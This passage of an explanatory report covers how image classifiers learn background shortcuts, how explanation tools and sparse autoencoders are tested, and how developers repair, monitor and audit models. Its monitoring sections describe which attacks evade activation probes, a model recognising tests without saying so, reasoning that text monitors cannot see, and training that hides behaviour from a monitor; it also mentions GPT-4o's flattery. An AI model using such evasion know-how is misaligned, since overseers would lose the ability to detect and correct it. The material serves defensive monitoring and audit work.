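3. Test each network on new images masked in the same way.

The square is the same size in every image, so it doesn't reveal the vehicle's size. Shaya repeated each run with three random seeds and also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always centered, so Shaya gave a fourth network only the square's position.

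| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square | not needed | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Chance | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

For the last column, Shaya trained the networks on sandstone and bare soil and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

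On MSTAR, the background-only network identified 73.3% of the vehicles from a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The vehicle-only network identified 98.5%, so the two sources of information overlap, and the 73.3% is not the background's share of recognition. Like a probe, a network trained without the vehicle shows only what information is available, not how much of it an ordinary network uses.

Results on the new scenes are better evidence of how the networks would perform in use. The network that saw whole images got 22.8% right and the one that saw only the vehicle got 30.8%, so including the background lowered accuracy. With only the background, accuracy was 75.6% on held-out images from the training scenes but 6.9% on the new ones, so what the networks learned about the background did not carry over to new places.

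Still, removing the background recovered only eight points of the drop. The vehicle-only network scored 94.7% on its training scenes and about 64 points lower on the new ones. Background may also have caused some of that loss. A typical vehicle in ATRNet-STAR fits in a 45 × 45 pixel box, but the square measured 80 × 80, so about two-thirds of the "vehicle-only" picture was shadow and nearby ground.

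### Earlier evidence and a popular story

Researchers have known about this problem in MSTAR for two decades. Shaya cites studies from 2004 and 2005 in which several recognition methods scored well by relying on background that the training and test images shared. Shaya also cites a later study in which Belloni and colleagues hid parts of the image from a classifier trained on whole images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the background and to 27% without the vehicle. The classifier evidently relied on both, although some of the drop may have occurred because the altered images looked unlike those it had trained on.

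*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides MSTAR images into vehicle, radar shadow and background, and measures each region's contribution with a Shapley value. With three regions, the exact calculation needs only 2³ = 8 versions of an image. Across eight networks, the background accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution, and in the four largest it contributed more than the vehicle did. The exact shares depend on what replaces a hidden region, which here was random noise.

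Li and colleagues also found one reason why the networks could use plain grassland to identify the type of vehicle. The brightness of a vehicle relative to the ground differed between types, and in the same way in the training and test images. This could happen if each type stood in its own patch of field, because taller, denser or wetter vegetation reflects radar differently. When the researchers rescaled the background to remove most of the difference, the background's contribution fell. The larger networks still relied on it, probably because its texture was unchanged.

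In a much older story, an army network seemed to detect tanks but had learned to recognize the weather, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny ones. The details change from one telling to the next, and nobody has produced the original experiment, so the story is probably a legend. MSTAR is a better example because it has published data and anyone can repeat the test.

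Training on many more radar images did not appear to make a network pay more attention to the vehicle. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a foundation model (a general model that others adapt to their own tasks) whose developers trained it on about 180,000 radar images by having it fill in hidden parts. After adaptation to each benchmark, it classified whole images about as accurately as the main network, which had started from ordinary photographs. But it scored higher on background alone, with 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. A developer comparing the two on the standard benchmark would not notice this difference.

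On new scenes, SARATR-X classified 16.8% of whole images correctly, and 26.1% when given only the vehicle. Shaya suggests that learning to fill in hidden parts of radar images teaches a model a lot about ground texture, but did not test this. The experiment covers one foundation model with one training recipe. The official ATRNet-STAR results rank the two types of network in the opposite order on new scenes, so the finding about background is more reliable than the experiment's ranking.

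### Unfamiliar angles and missing classes

A radar image also changes with the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four angles in ATRNet-STAR (15°, 30°, 45° and 60°) and tested them on the angles left out. Each network trained on 230 images per vehicle type, regardless of the number of angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Networks trained on a single angle scored 83–89% on that angle.

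Shaya concludes that accuracy depends largely on the gap to the nearest training angle. The averages support this, but gaps of the same size had very different effects. A network trained at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, while one trained at 45° scored only 41.6% at 60°. Engineers should therefore measure errors at each angle separately.

Training on more angles didn't help when the number of images stayed the same. At a 15° gap, accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Shaya points out that more angles might help if each came with plenty of images.

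The camera's angle also affects satellite photographs, but radar has its own distortions, so these percentages won't apply directly to optical images. The experiment is easy to repeat with them, though, because image files usually record the angle.

The next experiment is the most similar to ARI's case. Shaya trained networks on images of 40 vehicle types, with 30 types shown at two angles and the other 10 at only the first. The table shows how well the networks recognised those 10 types at the second angle.

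| Angle gap | No type has training images at the test angle | The other 30 types have them |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% |

More complete data on the other vehicles made the networks worse at recognising these ten. At the 45° gap, they assigned 89.5% of the images of the ten types to one of the 30 better-covered types, compared with 75% for random guessing. Shaya attributes this to the networks having learned to treat the look of the second angle as a cue for those 30 types. The networks recognised the 30 types fairly well at that angle (68.6%), so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

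The same could happen with terrain. A training set might show factories and warehouses in both snow and desert, but military sites only in desert. Snow would then be evidence that a site is civilian, and the classifier could label an Arctic base as a factory. Adding more images of factories in snow could make this worse. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with military installations. An engineer can first check for the problem without using the network, by counting the training images for each combination of class and terrain and looking for combinations with no images.

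### From a vehicle to a whole base

A tank can park anywhere, so the ground around it should not affect its label, but a base is partly defined by its surroundings. Double fences, guarded gates, access roads and empty strips of land are legitimate evidence that a human analyst would also use. If a classifier still recognised a base after the engineer had hidden all its buildings, it might be working correctly.

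The engineer therefore has to separate surroundings that belong to the site from those that happen to be nearby. One way is to edit the image. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the original image shows a base in a suburb, and the score is the output for "military facility" minus the output for "warehouse".

| | Suburb around it | Desert around it | Effect of desert |
|---|---|---|---|
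| Base | −1.0 | 2.5 | +3.5 |
| Warehouse | −4.0 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Effect of the base | +3.0 | +3.0 | |

The classifier does respond to the base, which raises the score by 3.0 in either setting. But it also uses desert as a shortcut. Desert raises the score by 3.5 whatever is built there, and without that increase the suburban base scores below zero. If the engineer swapped only the fences and gates and saw a similar effect, there would be nothing to repair. Editing can also leave visible seams that could affect the score, so the engineer should replace the suburb with a different suburb and check that the score barely changes.

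### Military facilities in the Functional Map of the World

*Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) describes the most useful public collection of optical images of whole sites. The collection has more than a million images from 207 countries, in 63 categories. One category is "military facility", and another, "false detection", is for boxes that contain none of the other 62.

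Christie and colleagues report an F1 score for each category. It combines precision P, the share of images labelled "military" that really are, with recall R, the share of military images that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A network given only images had an F1 score of 0.509 on military facilities, compared with an average of 0.679 over the 62 real categories. The best version for this category, which combined pictures from several dates with other data, reached 0.655. The error in ARI's example is a miss, so the relevant measure is recall, which F1 alone doesn't determine. An F1 of 0.509 would mean a recall of 0.509/(2 − 0.509), or about 34%, if precision were perfect, and a higher recall if precision were lower. The network may therefore have missed anything from none to about two-thirds of the military images.

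The *Supplementary Material* by Christie, Fendley and colleagues shows that when images were classified one at a time, military facilities scored below the average with all six versions of the classifier. Averaging the predictions over several dates raised their score from 0.517 to 0.564. One image may not show something that another does, so it is worth classifying images from other dates even when the original is recent.

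The clearest sign that a classifier could rely on a shortcut comes from a network that was given metadata but no images. The metadata included the approximate location, the date, the camera and sun angles, and the size of the box around the site. The network scored 0.426 on military facilities, more than twice its average of 0.193. Some of this information, such as size, is legitimate evidence, since a site two kilometres wide is more likely to be a base than a fire station. Relying on location is riskier, because a classifier that has learned where known bases are may overlook one somewhere else.

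Adding metadata to the images raised the score for military facilities by 0.09, about twice the average gain. To check whether metadata helped only by exploiting bias in the collection, Christie and colleagues removed every test case that the metadata-only network had got right. Metadata still improved the average, but only from 0.693 to 0.702. This is a severe test because metadata alone gives the wrong answer in every remaining case, as it would for a base in an unusual place.

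It is harder to find out which civilian classes the networks chose for military sites. In *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning*, Pritt and Chern (2020) describe a system that classified 83% of the images in this collection correctly and was second in a public contest at the time. They print a full table of its mistakes but discuss only those in non-military classes. The system mistook shipyards for ports 56% of the time and recognised only 24% of office buildings. Pritt and Chern note that people also struggle with both classes.

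Other models also confuse similar classes. *DOFA-CLIP* (2025) tested a model that matches satellite images to class names without training on labelled examples of those classes. Most of the model's common mistakes involved classes that people also confuse or that mean nearly the same thing, such as "mine" and "quarry". In *Good at captioning, bad at counting* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4V was right about only 6% of the images it labelled as military facilities, and it put many kinds of site under "multi-unit residential", though current models may do much better.

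Military facilities overlap with many other categories in Functional Map of the World, including runways, helipads, hangars, ports, shipyards and space facilities. Each bounding box has only one label, so a classifier that calls an airbase a "runway" is marked wrong even when the image contains one. Before looking for a cause inside the network, an engineer should separate errors that may come from this overlap, such as calling an airbase an airport, from errors that do not, such as calling it a shopping mall.

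The way Christie and colleagues built the collection may also make the task look easier than it is. They took candidate sites from volunteer-made maps and asked online workers to confirm each one from an image. A secret base is unlikely to be on such a map, and workers tended to reject sites they couldn't recognise. The maps gave 1,938 usable wind farm locations in the United States, but few made it into the collection, probably because a turbine is hard to spot from directly above. Workers could have rejected radar masts for the same reason.

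The collection also covers countries unevenly, with 18,750 image sequences from the United States, 540 from Iran and 371 from North Korea. Christie and colleagues tried giving rare categories more weight during training and saw no improvement, but extra weight doesn't add images of Iranian bases for the network to learn from.

Pritt and Chern point to a simpler problem. Shrinking a large image to fit the network removes detail, regardless of what the network has learned. Large sites can be tens of thousands of pixels across, while common networks accept images of 224 × 224 or 299 × 299 pixels. At half a metre per pixel, an image of a base 2 km wide would be 4,000 pixels across. After shrinking to 224, each pixel covers about 9 m, and a truck-mounted radar becomes a single dot.

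### Heatmaps over uniform land

If the image still contains the evidence, the next step is to find which part of the image the classifier used. Most explanation methods for satellite images show this as a heatmap, and nearly all of them come from work on ordinary photographs. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, tested five of these methods with ten quality measures on three collections of satellite images.

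Occlusion gave odd results. When the researchers covered part of a field with a black rectangle, the classifier's confidence in "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the image black, confidence was still 0.38. One reason is that a black rectangle is unlike anything in the training images. Another is that a field has no essential part, so whatever remains visible still looks like a field.

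How well these methods work depends on the installation. A base with one large radar dome resembles the photographs that researchers designed the methods for, and covering the dome should change the score. A depot with 50 identical sheds is more like a field. As with the patient's two mentions of stress, covering one shed barely changes the score while the others remain visible, so the heatmap stays pale everywhere.

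Methods that divide a fixed total among the pixels can also make large features look less important than they are. In one image, farmland and urban land had similar scores, but the farmland covered a much larger area, so its total was spread over more pixels. The highest value for any pixel was 0.02 for farmland and 0.18 for urban land. Similarly, a small gatehouse could look much more important than a huge airfield that contributed just as much to the label.

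GradCAM did best overall. It uses the network's last layer of activation maps, each of which shows where in the image some pattern occurs:

w_p = average over all positions of ∂s/∂A_p

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_p w_p A_p)

Here s is the score for a class and A_p is one activation map. GradCAM takes about a tenth of a second per image, compared with almost 29 seconds for LIME, which hides many combinations of image regions. But GradCAM gives each map a single weight for the whole image, so it can miss individual objects. Klotz and colleagues cite an image with five aircraft in which GradCAM marked only one.

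No method won on every measure, and some of the measures are doubtful. One counts how many of the highest-ranked pixels lie inside the correct area. GradCAM scored 50% on one collection and 48% on another, barely above the 47% and 45% for random heatmaps. On the third, it scored 74% against 59%. This measure is useless when one class fills the image, because every pixel is then in the correct area. Klotz and colleagues recommend starting with GradCAM, and using average colours instead of black when a quality measure requires covering pixels. They also warn that even a reliable measure may fail to identify true explanations.

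### Sparse autoencoders on aircraft and landscapes

A heatmap over a fence doesn't show whether the network detected a fence or just a straight line. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might help distinguish the two, but the published tests are on related problems, not this one.

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) used a classifier that sorted ordinary photographs of aircraft, taken mostly from the side rather than from above, into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE on the classifier's last layer and picked eight features that seemed to represent parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Blurring the area where a feature was strongest and the areas next to it changed the predicted family in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area of the same size.

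In that comparison, the chosen areas were nearly always on the aircraft, while a random area could be mostly sky, so the difference may partly reflect that aircraft matter more to the classifier than sky. Random areas on the aircraft would be a stricter control.

Switching off the features themselves never changed the predicted family, even when Sharma did so across the whole image. The SAE explained 99.8% of the variance, so poor reconstruction probably isn't the reason. Sharma thinks the evidence for a family is spread over many features. An engineer who found a "perimeter fence" feature could likewise use it to see which parts of the image the classifier might be using, but changing that feature alone would probably not correct the label.

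*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studies embeddings made from overhead images. An Earth embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for one place on the map, which others can reuse for their own tasks. The researchers trained SAEs on two public sets, AlphaEarth and Tessera, which have one embedding for every 10 × 10 m square. They then compared each SAE feature with existing maps of forests, cropland, water and other types of land cover.

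On AlphaEarth, 88% of the SAE's features matched at most one of 20 groups of land types, while a typical dimension of the original embedding matched 12. But most of those features matched no group, and when the researchers fixed the SAE's feature directions at random, the figure was 89%. Training the directions did improve reconstruction, leaving 2.7% of the variance unexplained instead of 22%. So the features were specific mainly because each was active in few places, not because the SAE had learned the right concepts.

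Benson and colleagues also tried using the SAE to find places that differ so much from a model's training data that its predictions there are likely to be wrong. This could be useful for a satellite classifier in unfamiliar terrain. When a model predicted tree height from AlphaEarth embeddings, distances between SAE codes ranked its errors better than distances between the original embeddings in 77 of 88 tests. But a random sparse code helped just as much, and the SAE brought no benefit when the task was predicting elevation. Benson and colleagues don't consider the method ready for practical use.

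Features can also combine a type of land with a region. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on models that compute an embedding from latitude and longitude alone. Some features matched one kind of landscape in one region, such as rainforest in the Amazon basin. Another was active for both farmland and desert, mostly in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. If a classifier for military sites used such an embedding, that feature could make a farm in those regions look more like a desert base.

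Betti and colleagues found a more practical use by accident, when a few of the most consistent features turned out to respond to flaws in satellite images around Greenland. An engineer whose classifier failed mainly in one region could look for a similar feature, correct the flaw in the images and classify them again. If the labels improved, the cause would be the image processing, not what the network had learned about bases.

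## Choosing a repair and monitoring the model afterwards

A tested explanation of a failure narrows the choice of repairs but usually leaves more than one. Suppose an engineer has shown that mentions of stress push the health chatbot towards reassurance. The operator could add a sentence to the prompt, remove the "stress" direction while the model runs, retrain the model, or leave the model unchanged and have a nurse read doubtful conversations. The table compares the main options, with rough time estimates for a developer who controls the model.

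| Repair | What the developer must know about the cause | Time to apply | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt or surrounding software | Which instruction, document or setting triggers the failure | Minutes to days | Other wording triggers the same fault, or the new instruction causes another |
| Steer at run time | A direction that affects the failure, and the layer where it works | Hours to days | Other answers change too, and strong steering garbles the output |
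| Edit the weights | Which components store the faulty association | Days | Related knowledge changes, or the association survives elsewhere |
| Fine-tune (train further on selected examples) | Only what good and bad answers look like | Days to weeks | The model learns a cue peculiar to the examples, or loses other abilities |
| Correct the data and retrain | Which training examples taught the fault | Hours for a small classifier, months for a large language model | Other data teach the same fault, or the new model has new ones |
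| Add an external filter | Only what a bad output looks like | Days | It misses unfamiliar cases and blocks good outputs |
| Send doubtful cases to a person | Only which cases are doubtful | As soon as staff are available | Reviewers get too many cases, or respond too late |

Developers can use fine-tuning, filters and human review without knowing what caused a failure, which is partly why they rely on them so much. An explanation of the failure often helps most by ruling out repairs. If the chatbot missed an emergency because the patient never mentioned when the headache began, no change to the weights will supply that fact, and the chatbot has to ask. If an old database record caused the satellite classifier's error, retraining the classifier wastes money.

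Developers can also combine a quick repair with a slow one. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-4o in 2025, when it changed the system prompt to limit the model's flattery and then restored the previous version of the model.

### Editing, retraining and human review

Editing weights demands the most precise explanation. Orgad and colleagues describe editing methods that treat an MLP layer as a store of keys and values, where the key is an incoming activation k and the value is what the layer's matrix W returns for it. In the simplest version, an engineer who wants the layer to return v* for k changes the matrix to

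W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new matrix returns exactly v* for k. For another activation k′, the output changes by (v* − Wk) × (kᵀk′)/(kᵀk). If k represents "headache after a stressful week" and the fraction is 0.3 for "tired after a stressful week", the second message gets 30% of the correction, whether or not its original output was wrong. Concept erasure in image generators similarly damages concepts it was not meant to change.

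Fine-tuning spreads the change over many weights. A version called LoRA keeps each large matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a thickness of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The choice of training examples matters more than the form of the weight update. If every urgent reply in the training set follows a message about a headache, the model may start sending everyone with a headache to hospital.

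Orgad and colleagues point out that retraining a flawed model is expensive and can introduce new problems. They consider targeted edits a promising alternative, but "not yet fully practical". Retraining a satellite classifier may take only hours, however, so correcting labels or adding pictures of bases in snow and retraining is usually the sensible first choice. A correct diagnosis may still lead to only a partial repair. In one case, hiding the background in radar images recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost on new scenes.

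How safe it is to send cases to a person depends on what the person does with them. Orgad and colleagues cite evidence that explanations do not reliably improve people's decisions. An analyst who sees a heatmap over a warehouse roof may accept the label "warehouse" without checking it. The operator should therefore compare the accuracy of the analyst using the software with that of the analyst alone.

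### An acceptance test

Interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with each other. Orgad and colleagues call this "grading on a curve" and want any repair based on interpretability to beat ordinary ones, such as a better prompt or a small LoRA adapter. The repair should also work on new cases and leave unrelated abilities intact.

For the chatbot, the ordinary repair could be to add one sentence to the system prompt: "Judge urgency by the symptoms, even if the patient blames stress." The engineer tests both repairs on the same messages, none of which were used to find the stress direction. The results below are invented.

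| Measure | Removing the stress direction | Adding the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed, of 100 | 62 | 55 |
| Correct warnings lost, of 400 | 12 | 4 |
| Harmless messages that now get a warning, of 1,000 | 20 | 35 |
| Unrelated questions answered correctly, of 1,000 (850 before the repair) | 841 | 849 |
| New failures of the same kind fixed, of 100 | 38 | 51 |

The new failures come from patients who blame their symptoms on poor sleep or a family quarrel.

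Removing the direction fixed seven more of the original failures than the sentence did, but this is weak evidence that it is the better repair. Both repairs ran on the same 100 messages, so only the messages that one fixed and the other didn't can show which is better. If 16 messages were fixed only by removing the direction and 9 only by the sentence, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. The sentence did clearly better on the new failures in this example, perhaps because the direction represents work stress and little else. Most engineers would probably choose the sentence unless the extra 15 false warnings per 1,000 harmless messages were a serious problem.

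A test set full of failures can also make a repair look better than it is. Let m be the share of emergencies that the chatbot misses, f the share of those misses that the repair fixes, and l the share of correct warnings that it loses. Then

net gain = f × m − l × (1 − m)

and the repair catches more emergencies only if m > l/(f + l). In the example, removing the direction has f = 62% and l = 3%, so it helps only if the chatbot misses more than 4.6% of emergencies. Adding the sentence helps if it misses more than 1.8%.

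In the triage experiment by Basu and colleagues, the best steering direction fixed 24% of missed hazards and lost 6% of correct detections. By the same calculation, it helps overall only if the model misses more than about 20% of hazards. Qwen missed 55% by their count, so steering increased the number it detected. If the direction had the same effects on a chatbot that missed only 5%, it would make that chatbot worse, fixing 12 misses and losing 58 correct warnings for every 1,000 hazards.

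### Probes as live monitors

No acceptance test covers every message that patients will write, so the operator also needs a way to notice failures after release. One option is to keep running a probe on the model's activations. Because steering corrected so few errors, Basu and colleagues suggest using their hazard probe to flag risky cases for a person to review.

A probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a linear probe on one layer needs 3,584 multiplications per token, while the model needs roughly 7 billion. A second language model that reads the whole conversation could need as much computation as the first.

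False alarms are the harder problem, and their burden depends on how rare hazards are. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of hazards (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of harmless messages (its specificity). Of Basu and colleagues' 200 real patient messages, 12 (6%) were hazards. A chatbot that also answers questions about vitamins and sore knees might receive far fewer, say 0.1%.

| In 10,000 messages | 6% hazards | 0.1% hazards |
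|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 600 | 10 |
| Caught | 540 | 9 |
| Missed | 60 | 1 |
| False alarms | 470 | About 500 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 53% | 1.8% |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns. In the first, about half the alerts a nurse opens point to a real hazard. In the second, only about 1 in 56 do, and the nurse may well stop reading them carefully. For a service with 40 million daily users who send one message each, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 2 million false alarms a day.

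Basu and colleagues' data show the effect on a small scale. Qwen's replies to 21 of the 200 real messages counted as warnings, and 18 of these were false alarms. The exact numbers are doubtful because the faulty phrase-matching software produced them, but with only 12 hazards among 200 messages, even a decent detector would raise many false alarms.

A second monitor can reduce false alarms. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, makes independent errors, and reads every alert in the 0.1% column. It keeps about 8 of the 9 real alerts and about 25 of the 500 false ones, so the nurse has about 33 messages to read instead of 509. However, about one more hazard in every ten is missed. If both monitors react to the same harmless phrase, such as "chest day at the gym", the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

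### Monitors at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Reflection AI

Google DeepMind has put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments behind this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They tested many probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models instructed to classify the same prompts. Running a probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model.

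Long inputs caused the worst failures. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a 20-token request for an attack hidden in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code barely changes the average. This probe missed 99.13% of attacks in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that averages scores over ten-token windows and uses the highest average, which reduced the share missed to 3%. A medical monitor has the same problem when a patient mentions a sudden headache halfway through a long conversation.

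Taking the highest score means that every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. Another design that relied on single high-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Training directly on long prompts was another option for Kramár and colleagues, but it raised the cost of training about 22-fold.

The table compares their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier.

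| Error on test prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags short, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Flags long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misses short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses long attacks | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses attacks that build up over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses attacks rewritten as stories to avoid detection | 42.5% | 20.7% |

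These results come from test sets chosen to differ from the training data, and error rates on live traffic could be higher or lower. The threshold also reflects Google's priorities. Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate when they set it, which makes sense when nearly all users are harmless. A hospital would probably choose a lower threshold and accept more alerts.

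When the two classifiers are combined, the probe clears prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and passes the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the weighted error was lower than with either classifier alone. A cheaper version still had a lower error than Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap for most of these settings, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. A health service could use the same arrangement and send the uncertain cases to a nurse.

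Anthropic developed a similar design for blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a linear probe that uses activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the probe stopped attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. If 0.1% of messages were hazards, a medical monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate and 90% sensitivity would raise about 10 false alarms for every 9 hazards it caught.

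The probe and a separate classifier were also less likely to make the same mistakes than two separate classifiers were, which makes a second check worthwhile. Combining them improved protection and used less compute. However, the probe wrongly flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifier did. A monitor with a low false-alarm rate on general conversation may therefore have a higher rate among the users who matter most. For a health chatbot, these could be people with chronic illnesses who write about alarming symptoms every week.

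The most recent results come from Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, they trained a probe with about 350,000 weights on the company's language model, Beam. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates its score at every token, so it can raise an alert in the middle of a reply. The researchers labelled short chunks of each conversation separately, because a harmful request may get a harmless refusal.

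The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%, with thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. Running the probe on one extra graphics processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. In a replay of earlier attacks, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. An attack counted as blocked if the alert came by the end of the reply, which may be too late if Beam has already run a harmful command.

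The comparison with Kimi K3 probably favours the probe, because Alfano and colleagues trained it on more than a million chunks labelled by a language model and the test used the same kind of label. They also left chunks unlabelled when the labelling process gave conflicting answers, so the scores exclude many of the borderline cases that would be hard for a live monitor to classify. However, they set the threshold using difficult harmless conversations, so the alert rate for ordinary users might be below 5%.

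All three monitors are designed to detect misuse of a model. Patients don't disguise their symptoms to escape detection, so a medical monitor wouldn't face the attacks that Google's probe handled worst. But it would have to detect danger that the patient may not have recognised. Nobody has published comparable results from a live health chatbot.

### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect. Tools that turn activations into text, such as Anthropic's natural-language autoencoder, could reveal a problem nobody had thought to look for. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although this did not appear in its replies. They confirmed the findings with other methods.

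Lindsey reported on 3 December 2026 that such tools were becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. According to Lindsey, the company's interpretability team now favours work that should improve safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only text may therefore miss more.

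Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific problems and measuring the results (Nanda, Engels et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

The natural-language autoencoder's explanations contain many false details, which fits Lindsey's caution about reliability. Running the tool on every message would also produce far too much text to read. It would be more practical to run a probe that takes little compute on every message, generate text only for the few it flags, and treat that text as a lead. If the phrase "anxious patient" appears in alert after alert, the engineer has a new hypothesis to test by patching. This gives up some of the tool's main advantage, because the tool is never used on messages the probe doesn't flag. The operator can recover part of that advantage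 by also generating text for a small random sample of messages.

### Keeping the monitor honest

Reviewers who read only alerts never see the hazards the monitor missed, so they also need to read some unflagged messages. With the assumed monitor and 6% hazards, 60 of the 8,990 unflagged messages are hazards, and a random sample of 450 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. With 0.1% hazards, only one in 9,491 unflagged messages is a hazard, and the same chance requires a sample of about 28,000. At that rate, running written test cases with known answers through the live system is more practical. Those cases should include the original failures, because a later update could bring them back.

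Updates can also break the monitor. A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of a model, and further training may change those activations while the probe's scores still look normal. A steering direction may stop working for the same reason. After each update, the operator should rerun the acceptance test and reset the monitor's threshold on fresh conversations before relying on the probe or the steering direction. Training a model against its own monitor can also make the monitor less reliable, because training favours any change that lowers the score, including changes that hide the behaviour without removing it.

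## What an outside auditor can establish, and what the law requires

A developer can rerun a failed input, patch activations and search the training data, but an outside auditor can do only what the developer permits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity for independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards, and distinguishes it from explainability. A model that nobody can explain may still be auditable if its owner keeps good records and lets others test it.

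### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what auditors can do with different kinds of access. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token. White-box access covers weights, activations and gradients, and lets auditors fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

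| Access | Health chatbot | Video generator | Satellite classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Change one detail of a patient's message and count the warnings | Run ordinary lesson prompts many times and have people judge the clips | Compare error rates across terrains, seasons and camera angles |
| Partial | Measure how strongly the model prefers "seek" to "wait" | Fix the seed and view the unfinished clip after each denoising step | Read the score for every class while greying out parts of the image |
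| Full weights | Train probes and patch activations between matched messages | Find the layers and steps where a stereotype enters | Check whether a "desert" direction changes the label |
| Documents and data | Read the system prompt, the logs and the reward signals | Inspect captions, training images and filter rules | Check the class list, the labels and the dates of the images |

An auditor who has a model's full weights still needs documents. The explanations offered for Grok's antisemitic posts, GPT-4o's flattery and the Minab strike came mainly from records rather than from analysis of activations. An auditor who had Grok's weights but not the instructions that xAI blamed for the posts would have tested a different system from the one that praised Hitler.

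Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box auditor, who can only query a system, can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. If a video generator never shows a caricature, the denoiser may not produce any, or the filter may be catching them all. In the second case, caricatures could appear when another company uses the model without the filter. Developers who know the test questions can also correct only those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place.

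Developers often refuse deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors could run any computation they like through a remote interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, with secure rooms and legal agreements as possible further protection. In their comparison, this arrangement allows every test that full access does, so the risk of leaks is a weak reason to rule out internal tests altogether. But they compare only which tests an auditor could run, not how often those tests find a fault.

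### Do internal tools help auditors?

Researchers measure what an auditor can find with auditing games, in which one group trains a hidden fault into a model and another group looks for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the planted objective in Anthropic's 2025 game. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and nobody can play the same game again without already knowing the answer.

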